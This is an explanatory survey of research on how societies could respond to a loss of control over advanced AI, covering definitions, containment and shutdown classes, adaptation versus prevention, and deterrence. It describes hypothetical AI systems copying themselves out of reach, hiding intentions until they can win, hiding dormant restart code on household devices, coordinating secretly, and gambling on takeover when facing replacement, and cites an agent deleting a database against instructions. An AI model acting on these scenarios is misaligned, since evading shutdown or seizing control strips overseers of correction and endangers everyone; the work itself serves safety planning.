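# Adaptation to loss of control over advanced AI: what societies could do afterwards, and how this differs from prevention

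## What loss of control means and what a response consists of

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised situation in which AI systems act in the world and no person or institution can direct or stop them. Most research deals with prevention, which includes training systems to do what their developers intend, testing them before release, and restricting what they can reach. A smaller body of work, most of it written since 2024, asks what a society could still do if prevention failed. It might contain the systems, remove them, limit the harm, restore lost services, or learn to live with systems it cannot remove. These measures fall under adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. Most are a form of adaptation called remedy, which limits what follows from a first harm. Two other forms, avoidance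 and defence, act earlier.

### Definitions and grades

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus review by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents, can do many kinds of task. For this scenario to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

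For anyone planning a response, the most important words are "costly" and "impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does, which may or may not include a recovery that is feasible but ruinously costly. The newer wording covers both costly and impossible recovery, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response scheme on the difference between them. A response plan is useful only if control can be regained, even at great cost. Otherwise only earlier preparation can help, especially preparation that turns impossible cases into costly ones. The impossible cases include futures in which people survive but are permanently marginalised, as well as extinction.

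Calling a loss of control "costly" or "impossible" to reverse describes how the incident ends, but the people dealing with it have to decide how to respond before then. A government that wrongly judged control impossible to regain would give up when it could have succeeded. The opposite mistake might lead it to shut down its power grid for nothing.

Other definitions are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that, read literally, this covers things that already happen, as when a coding system wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of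 Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition does not require that control be hard to regain.

To clarify what loss of control means, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. They placed these 12 on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then derived three grades of loss of control from the result.

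The lowest grade, deviation, covers events that do limited harm and are easy to stop, like the wiped database. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as an event of national importance. The next grade, bounded loss of control, covers events that do great damage and are difficult, perhaps very expensive, but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this grade. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually take the machines offline despite its resistance. The highest grade, strict loss of control, covers harm that is both maximal and permanent. It contains the remaining four scenarios, which all end in human extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues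 for keeping the grades separate because people who conflate them will overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

The grades are useful vocabulary, but the graph behind them is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same economic loss figure to stand in for both severity and persistence. All the points therefore fall along a single line, and the graph cannot show an event that is mild but impossible to eradicate, such as the spread of modest self-copying programs that nobody manages to delete. A society might have to live with such an event. Stix and colleagues also left out gradual human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. The three grades have no obvious place for a humanity that survives in permanent subordination, which Gruetzemacher would count among the impossible cases.

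In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that writers on the subject rarely define control before saying that someone has lost it. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, excluding those that would come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires the power to set and revise goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles ("requisite variety" in cybernetics), and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

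On this account, we always have to ask who is in control and at what level. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. The crew could have lost four watertight compartments and still kept the ship, but the iceberg opened five and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though later than planned.

Applied to AI, this definition shifts attention from the machine to what people want to protect. A society might fail to recapture an AI system and still feed itself, or it might stop the system by cutting the electricity and lose nearly everything the shutdown was meant to save. The definition is broad enough to also cover a skidding truck and a deadlocked parliament, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. It would therefore be a poor criterion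 for declaring an emergency, but it is better than the narrower definitions for judging whether an emergency measure would do more good than harm.

### Adversary or accident, sudden or gradual

In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to control it. For example, a model might copy itself to servers outside its developer's reach so that nobody can switch it off. An accidental loss of control happens without any system seeking it. Automated agents might compete for electricity so fast that they exhaust the supply before a human can step in.

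Gruetzemacher separates adversaries from accidents because they call for different tools. An adversary adapts, so responders have to escalate step by step and hold each measure until they have verified that it worked. An accident tends to stop once someone breaks the link between the interacting systems, and an automatic circuit breaker may be enough to do this. Telling the two apart during an incident could be hard. Gruetzemacher describes deeply embedded systems whose combined behaviour resembles a deliberate attack but arises from complexity alone, and he offers no method for recognising the difference.

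Sources also differ on whether accidents belong to the subject. The *Singapore Consensus* includes cases in which people passively cede control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to active cases, in which systems undermine control, and covers over-reliance on AI elsewhere in the report. Gruetzemacher adopts that chapter's definition and applies it to both kinds of case.

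Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. A sudden loss might begin when a capable system escapes, and for a short time the system would still depend on a few identifiable machines. A gradual loss might take years, as organisations hand over more and more decisions until their staff no longer have the skills to take them back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual emergence as more likely. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when control was lost. This complicates emergency planning, because responders need to know when to act.

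### The phases of a response

Gruetzemacher divides the response into five steps: detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. They follow the sequence that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends for computer security incidents. He works out only the last three.

Detection means noticing that a system has begun to act outside human control. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments and developers had no agreed list of warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. Once a developer releases a model openly, others can modify and run it with hardly any oversight.

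Verification means establishing whether the alarm is real and what kind of incident caused it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Verification matters more when the measures being considered are more destructive. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, but he concedes that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly, and his scheme does not solve this problem.

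Containment stops the system from spreading or acting freely. It does not have to destroy it. The method is to take away what the system needs in order to run, and Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure:

- data centres, which supply the computing
- networks, which connect copies of the system to one another and to the world
- autonomous robots, which let it act physically
- production facilities, which make new equipment
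- the generation and distribution of electricity

He ranks them roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause, with electricity the worst. An AI system would need all five to operate globally, but could keep running locally with only some of them. Robots and factories presumably matter most for a system that has to keep running after human maintenance ends, whereas a software agent that people unwittingly keep supplied could do without either. Responders also may not know which machines the system occupies. Gruetzemacher expects that they may therefore have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would cause most of the collateral damage.

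Gruetzemacher divides incidents into three classes by severity, which determines how far the response should go. A Class 0 response stays within a single facility. Operators monitor more closely, isolate the affected machines, or perhaps deploy another AI system against the first. In Class 1, authorities restrict critical infrastructure by shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting or segmenting networks, and disabling autonomous machines. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown that extends to electricity and production. It would probably interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where complete human disempowerment is imminent.

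Moving up a class is justified roughly when the damage from the incident reaches the damage that the new measure itself would cause. Responders who counted only harm already done would act too late against a system that stays quiet while it spreads, so they would have to guess at the expected harm.

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is also likely to be abrupt. A system that has left one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three, so the authorities may have few options between isolating a building and disrupting a region. Class 1 assumes that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which would not be true of one that had spread across consumer devices. If copies run in several countries, no government can contain them all unless the others cooperate or it violates their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher lists this among the gaps in his own framework.

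Even a Class 0 loss of control can cause serious harm. An agent confined to one data centre would be easy to shut down, but it could first release malware that exploits many unknown software flaws, and shutting it down would not undo the damage.

Neutralisation removes the contained system so that people can lift containment without losing control again. After an accident, switching off the mechanism that let the systems coordinate may be enough. An adversary could make neutralisation much harder. In Gruetzemacher's example, a system splits its files across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when it finds signs that the authorities are relaxing containment. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete assurance that the system was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the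 damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

Recovery restores services and institutions. It has to repair the damage done by both the AI system and the response, and the damage from the response grows with every day that neutralisation takes. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by more than its speed, and would consider it inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off later choices. The order of the phases is flexible here, because recovery can begin under containment alone, though it will be harder than after complete removal.

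### A young literature

An early paper by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) treats loss of control as one of three scenarios for emergency preparedness in the US federal government. Most of the work specifically about response dates from 2025 and 2026, and Gruetzemacher calls the field "nascent". There is little official planning either. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites China's national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. But the list names areas for monitoring and prevention, so it is weak evidence of any plan for what to do after control is lost.

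Much of the literature is conceptual. A framework like Gruetzemacher's can put questions in a sensible order, but he has not tested it, and the review by Stix and colleagues measures what authors have imagined. Game theorists work out what follows from the interests and powers they assume. Engineering studies and legal reviews give better answers to narrower questions, such as whether a shutdown would work and who could order it. Historical cases have real outcomes, but they only partly resemble an AI incident. Crisis exercises put people under something like the pressure of a decision. In a series run by RAND, participants play a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which has to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal confusion about authority or information, but their designers decide what the AI system does. The incidents of 2026 are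 the most direct and most recent evidence.

Laboratory studies offer evidence on whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies that would make a response necessary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 of these studies, covering eight properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. None of the studies did well on the last criterion. Overall, the paper judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. Only two studies tested autonomous replication, the property that matters most for containment, and their findings pointed in opposite directions.

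The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the more capable ones that followed. Newer tests could provide that evidence. But Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to responsibly gather strong evidence about the most dangerous properties, because a sufficiently realistic experiment would be too dangerous to run.

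## How adaptation differs from prevention

Preventing a loss of control and responding to one are hard to separate in practice, because people can lose control in stages and the same measure may help at several of them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to separate them. It distinguishes adaptation from measures that change AI capabilities or who has access to them.

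### The causal chain

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five links. Their example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model for spear phishing, or sending fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. A developer creates the capability (development) and it becomes available (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One email fools an employee, and the criminal gains access to confidential files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact). Each kind of measure acts just before one of these links.

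| Link | Measure acting just before it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Change to capabilities | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Change to access | The developer offers the model only through an interface it can monitor |
| Use | Avoidance | Companies make staff contact details harder to find, and the state threatens punishment |
| Initial harm | Defence | Companies train staff to spot phishing and let very few people open sensitive files |
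| Impact | Remedy | The manufacturer keeps false documents among the real ones to mislead a buyer |

Bernardi and colleagues classify a measure by the point in the chain where it takes effect, even if someone carries it out earlier or later. Punishment follows a crime, but they count it as avoidance because its main use is to discourage further crimes. The false documents count as a remedy even though the company has to plant them before the theft. Most remedies for loss of control would also have to be prepared beforehand, or they would come too late.

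### The climate comparison and the reasons for adapting

Bernardi and colleagues compare their two groups of measures to mitigation and adaptation in climate policy. Mitigation addresses the cause of warming by cutting net carbon dioxide emissions, while adaptation reduces the damage from the warming that still occurs. Bernardi gives flood defences and changes of crop as examples of adaptation in a shorter essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Governments pursue both mitigation and adaptation, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

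The comparison works better for accidents than for adversaries. A capable AI system working against its operators might search for gaps in their defences, which rising water does not do. Engineers can also learn from one flood before the next, but an irreversible loss of control would leave no second attempt. Road safety, another of Bernardi's precedents, depended on learning from repeated failures. Deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, but only after decades of accidents.

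Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why changing capabilities will not be enough. One is that training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By January 2025, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. To keep a capability from spreading, governments would have to supervise ever smaller actors, perhaps eventually individual citizens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

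Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company gave researchers access. Closed models are vulnerable too. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 study that collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 models in commercial use.

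Lastly, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without any knowledge of virology cannot help a bioterrorist, a student or a vaccine researcher.

These reasons fit misuse better than loss of control. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also starts from falling costs. Toner calls the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. But Toner excludes loss of control from the argument and is much less hopeful about adapting to it, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. There might also be no buffer. A misuse threat becomes serious when the capability reaches attackers, whereas a developer could lose control of a leading model the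 first time it runs, before anyone outside the company knows the capability exists. Society could then prepare only from forecasts.

### The case of AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies replace human decision-makers with AI because it seems cheaper or better, without intending harm. As the systems produce work that people cannot easily check, institutions come to rely on AI auditors as well. Other authors call a broader version of this process gradual disempowerment.

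In this chain, the use is the growing reliance on AI. The initial harm occurs once AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them effectively. The impact could be biased or reckless decisions, a loss of human skills, or an existential catastrophe if the systems' goals are incompatible with human ones.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate avoidance, defence and remedy with several ideas, but make no claim about their merits. For avoidance, regulators could limit automation in certain industries and government posts until AI systems had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. For defence, the law could require human review, as a US bill proposed in 2023 for nuclear launches. Auditors could also examine AI decisions before anyone acted on them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, government agencies could remove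 harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, as antitrust agencies intervene against corporate decisions that hurt consumers. Institutions could also share incident reports to uncover patterns of failure too diffuse for any of them to see alone.

What counts as prevention in this case depends on where in the chain we place the loss of control. If society loses control when it first hands over important decisions, human review is already a response. If it loses control when oversight stops working, which is where Bernardi and colleagues place the initial harm, human review is prevention and removing the AI executive is a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. On that definition, an agency that can still dismiss an AI executive at modest cost has not lost control, so even removing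 the executive is prevention. The loss of control then comes at the end of the chain, which leaves no later stage for a response.

Bernardi and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, that people can map these onto the chain in several equally valid ways, and that what counts as the initial harm in an accident is especially open to choice. For planning a response, it seems most useful to treat the loss of control as the initial harm. Containment, neutralisation and recovery then all count as remedies.

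Whether an action counts as prevention also depends on whose control is in question. Chin and colleagues argue that a well-designed system can absorb a loss of control at a lower level before it spreads upwards. If a company's board can no longer overrule its AI, the company has lost control of its own affairs, but the state may still be able to step in. That intervention would respond to the company's loss of control while helping to prevent the state from losing control too.

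Other classifications divide the measures differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and reserves "adapt" for longer-term changes such as new standards and insurance. It lists audits under resisting and human review under absorbing, since people can keep critical functions going when an AI system fails. Bernardi and colleagues put both under defence. They also include there work on making AI systems act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them. This is alignment research, which changes the system itself, although elsewhere in the paper they count training a model to behave more safely as a change to capabilities.

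More fundamentally, the proposed remedy assumes that someone still has the power to remove the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists what such an intervention requires. People must be able to observe what the AI is doing and trace it to its source. Whoever is responsible needs real authority and must be able to interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. An antitrust agency facing an ordinary company can usually count on all of this. An agency facing an AI system that runs a hospital network might have the legal power to remove it but no staff able to run the hospitals afterwards. It might also depend on AI auditors to identify harmful systems. The growing reliance on AI that causes the initial harm would then weaken the remedy too, so the agency would need to maintain its own human expertise long before it had any reason to use it.

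### Response as a second layer of defence

All these authors want prevention, but they disagree about how much effort response deserves beside it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat response as the middle one of three layers. Prevention reduces the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, and response reduces the chance that it becomes global. Resilience, in their narrower sense of the word, reduces the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

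p = c × g × e

where c is the probability of a catastrophe, g the probability that it becomes global if it happens, and e the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose that c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%, so that p is 1%. Halving any of the three would halve p. Cutting c by five percentage points would therefore halve p, while cutting g by five points would lower p by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which probability they can halve most often with the resources they have. The cheapest improvements in each layer eventually run out, so a large enough budget should be split among all three. They make an exception where g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. For example, little can be done to keep a large asteroid impact from becoming a global catastrophe, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

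Loss of control might resemble the asteroid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They expect such a risk to grow in one or a few large steps, which leaves few opportunities to respond. Blocking even one step would still help a great deal. A deliberate adversary could also anticipate the survivors' plans. The case for response depends heavily on g, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not estimate for this example. If preparation can turn impossible cases into costly ones, as Gruetzemacher argues, then g is not fixed.

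*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) is far more pessimistic. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. Krueger calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and concludes that the main task is an international ban on developing more powerful systems. But if response could halve g, it would reduce the risk of extinction exactly as much as halving c would. Krueger's conclusion therefore depends on the further assumption that response cannot do much, which Krueger asserts without argument in a very short essay.

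Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, prioritise resilience. They argue that restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They are writing about misuse, though, so they contradict Krueger less than they appear to. Fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids would hinder a rogue AI as well as a human attacker, but they do not argue that it would be enough to stop a rogue AI.

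The case for response is strongest for smaller incidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, failures in complex systems with tightly connected parts combine in ways that nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen whatever safety devices people install. Jackson expects the same once companies add fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar point about prevention that works 99% of the time, which would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once over a hundred independent occasions. However, most of the accidents Jackson has in mind fall well short of a national catastrophe, so they are a good reason to prepare for the milder grades of loss of control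 but provide little evidence about the worst grade.

### Whether response plans weaken prevention

A plan for failure could make failure seem more acceptable. A developer might release a riskier model because the authorities have a way to contain it, or a government might put off regulation for the same reason. Bernardi and colleagues say their main concern about their paper is that readers might take it as a call to do less about capabilities. They add that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky decisions.

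Their argument can be read that way. The framework holds the spread of AI fixed, yet one of the benefits they claim for adaptation is that it would let society allow more open release. That might be worthwhile for misuse, but it is more doubtful for loss of control, because wider release would also put more copies of a model out of reach of any shutdown.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between the layers out of their analysis, but their formula shows how large this effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit of a response plan. A plan that halved g would still reduce the risk of extinction unless it made the initial catastrophe at least twice as likely. That is a wide margin, but it takes only extinction into account. If the plan made catastrophes 50% more likely, the risk of extinction would still fall by a quarter, but people would live through more catastrophes.

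There is little direct evidence on whether planning has this effect. Chatham House (2026) observes that lasting international rules have more often followed disasters than foresight. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. An effective response might therefore hold back prevention by reducing the shock that would have made governments act. Planning might equally help prevention, since an AI crisis could create only a brief opportunity for cooperation, and governments that had already planned together would be readier to use it. We can't tell from the historical cases which is more likely, because they show only what followed a disaster, not how earlier preparation affected the will to prevent it.

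Mengesha replies that planning for failure "does not weaken the case for prevention", which remains the better way overall to reduce existential risk. In its study of ways to shut down a rogue AI, RAND likewise calls prevention paramount. But Mengesha argues that additional effort may achieve more if it goes to response, because so little has been done there. For example, developers' safety policies have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of the company's systems but then fails to improve itself further.

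Response is also short of money. Its benefits are spread so widely that no single company gains much by paying for it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known spending on resilience as small relative to investment in AI. Response is therefore unlikely to be taking resources from prevention at present, but developers could still cite society's preparedness as an excuse. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that "resilience" could become an "empty buzzword" and proposes measuring what each company contributes.

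Another reply is that prevention and response need many of the same things. Somani and colleagues' recommendations for containment and mitigation include alignment research, stronger protection of model weights and a better safety culture, which would all normally count as prevention. Apollo Research combines rules on deployment, testing, monitoring and emergency plans in one system of defence. Gruetzemacher adds that credible containment could deter an adversarial AI from attempting a takeover, in which case preparing a response would itself be prevention. Deterrence would work only on an AI that knew about the preparations and weighed its chances of success.

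The overlap makes response cheaper, but it also makes the layers less independent. If developers' monitoring misses a system that is evading control, a containment plan that relies on the same monitoring fails too. In the formula, g is high in exactly those cases where prevention has already failed. Only measures that do not depend on the developer noticing anything would still work, such as food reserves and hand-operated shutdown switches for power systems. These measures have the least in common with prevention, so they are the ones that would compete with it for money.

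## Whether one can plan for a loss that may be irreversible

A sceptic could say that response plans are useless against the losses of control that matter most. This objection combines two well-known arguments that were originally about whether developers can make advanced AI safe, but that also apply easily to emergency planning.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. An AI system with goals of its own has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people can still correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning. In the worst case, the system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that it can dominate everyone else. Any attempt to stop it would then fail, and the loss of control would be permanent.

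Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that humanity would get no second attempt. They call the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone "Before", and the period when it could do so "After". Developers can test their methods only Before, because a failed test After would kill them, but the methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to see how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so his behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

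Applied to emergency planning, the objection has four steps:

1. A system able to take control would hide its intentions until it could win.
2. When it acted, it would succeed, and nobody could try again.
3. Any system that people manage to contain was therefore unable to take control.
4. A response plan thus covers only cases that did not need it.

Gruetzemacher blames the assumption that a loss of control is unmanageable for how little work there is on managing one.

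The last step of the objection doesn't follow, even if the others are right. A system that cannot take over the world might still do enormous damage, and people would badly need a plan for stopping it. Most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found are of this recoverable kind. The objection applies only to the worst grade of loss. Even there, it depends on the assumptions that dangerous capability arrives all at once, that the system is sure of winning, and that people know which case they are in.

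### How suddenly capability arrives

In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher argues that if AI improves step by step, some systems should be strong enough to attempt something harmful but too weak to take over. Companies are giving AI systems longer tasks and more responsibility. For a takeover to come as a complete surprise, these systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. An early model would also have to identify with its successors so strongly that it was content to wait for them to act. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow over time. If people ignored those failures, humanity would have had many chances to prevent a takeover and missed them all.

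Others reply that developers could fix every failure they observe and still miss the one that matters, at a level of capability where they cannot repeat the test. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They expected an invading army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army came through too fast for that. The invasion was gradual, with battalions crossing one after another, but France could not learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

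Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Viking 1 lander on Mars, is closer to the problem of response. Engineers on Earth could send it software updates by radio to fix faults after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact. Responders to an AI incident could make the same kind of mistake if they cut networks to contain a system and also lose the connections they need to coordinate the rest of the response.

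One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay restates the problem in terms of control engineering, saying that control fails when a system drifts off course faster than people can correct it. On Viking 1, the rate of correction fell to zero. The French misjudged both rates, expecting the Germans to advance more slowly and their own troops to arrive sooner.

Gradual AI progress helps only if people can respond in the time it gives them. For planners, whether people can do so is a more useful question than whether progress is continuous, because preparation can make them faster. Nobody in these discussions has measured how fast AI is progressing or how fast people can respond. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay presenting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's pessimistic view, guesses that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before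 it became clearly superintelligent.

A sudden jump in capability might also leave some time to respond. Gruetzemacher classifies adversarial systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A capable system that has just escaped still depends on a few identifiable machines, so a quick response could work during what he calls the "self-exfiltration window". But a system that stayed where it was until people had embedded it in infrastructure would avoid this window.

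### One system or many

So far the discussion has treated the adversary as a single system. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguishes four forms of decisive strategic advantage:

- **Unilateral:** one AI system could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- **Coordination:** a group of systems could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so.
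- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose power if enough systems sought it separately within a short time.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen even if the separate attempts were spread over a long time.

Response is most useful when AI systems try to escape human control without coordinating. In Carlsmith's example, one system escapes in one country, and later another escapes elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months later, but they may have to deal with both at once if it comes only days later. So how quickly people contain an escape and recover from it partly determines whether the systems have any advantage.

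Carlsmith argues that society should aim never to let a single AI system gain a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Much of that strength would probably come from other AI systems, such as those defending computer networks against AI hackers. But these systems might be able to take over together. Preventing them from communicating secretly would help, though Carlsmith doubts that this would work against highly superintelligent systems.

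A response could even trigger further attempts to seize power. Carlsmith notes that a war, a natural disaster or another breakdown of order could make such attempts more attractive to many AI systems at once. An emergency shutdown of networks or electricity might have the same effect, so responders would also have to watch systems that had behaved well until then.

### Turning impossible cases into costly ones

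Gruetzemacher agrees with the sceptic that a response plan is unnecessary for scenarios where recovery is impossible. But whether recovery is possible depends partly on the world in which the system acts. He suggests that experts list every scenario where recovery is impossible, then look for measures that would make it possible. For example, if every large power plant had a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack could bypass, a system that seized the plants' computers would still not control the electricity supply. Monitoring the equipment used to engineer pathogens could close off another route to a decisive advantage.

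Only a complete list would give full protection, and people cannot be sure they have thought of everything a more intelligent adversary might try. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that drawing up the list would take significant resources and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures would also do little unless countries worldwide adopted them. An incomplete list could still be worthwhile, because closing the easiest routes would leave a system with plans more likely to fail.

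Uncertainty about success could deter a system from trying. Suppose that a takeover would succeed with probability q. Let V be the value of success to the system, F the value of failure, and S the value of continuing to cooperate. A system that weighs its options in this way will attempt a takeover only if

qV + (1 − q)F > S

If success were worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 20 (all invented values), an attempt would have a higher expected value than cooperation only if its chance of success were above 20%. Better containment lowers that chance, while bargaining would try to raise the value of cooperation.

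Containment deters an AI system only if the threat is credible. A government's threat to shut down the power grid may not be credible if millions of its own citizens could die as a result. Gruetzemacher counts food supplies and other preparations for a shutdown as part of the deterrent because they make leaders more likely to carry out the shutdown.

Deterrence is weakest against a system that has little to lose. Gruetzemacher warns that systems expecting to be replaced soon may take large risks. If replacement reduced the value of cooperation from 20 to 1 in the example above, a 1% chance of success would be nearly enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Developers routinely replace their models, so this could be common.

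Such a gamble would also contradict the first step of the sceptical argument, because the system would act before it was sure of winning. A participant in the discussion of the *Non-review* suggests that an AI with a 10% chance of winning might still try, because it expects more powerful AI systems later. Nine times out of ten, the attempt would fail and people could learn from it, though perhaps after great damage. This is one reason to prepare for attempts by systems that are not yet strong enough to win.

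### Not knowing which case it is

People may not know whether a system already has a decisive advantage. If the situation is hopeless, a response changes nothing, so planners can decide as if control were recoverable. They need to know only that the chance of recovery is large enough to justify responding, not exactly how large it is. The main exception is a future in which people survive under AI control, because a failed shutdown could leave them worse off than doing nothing would.

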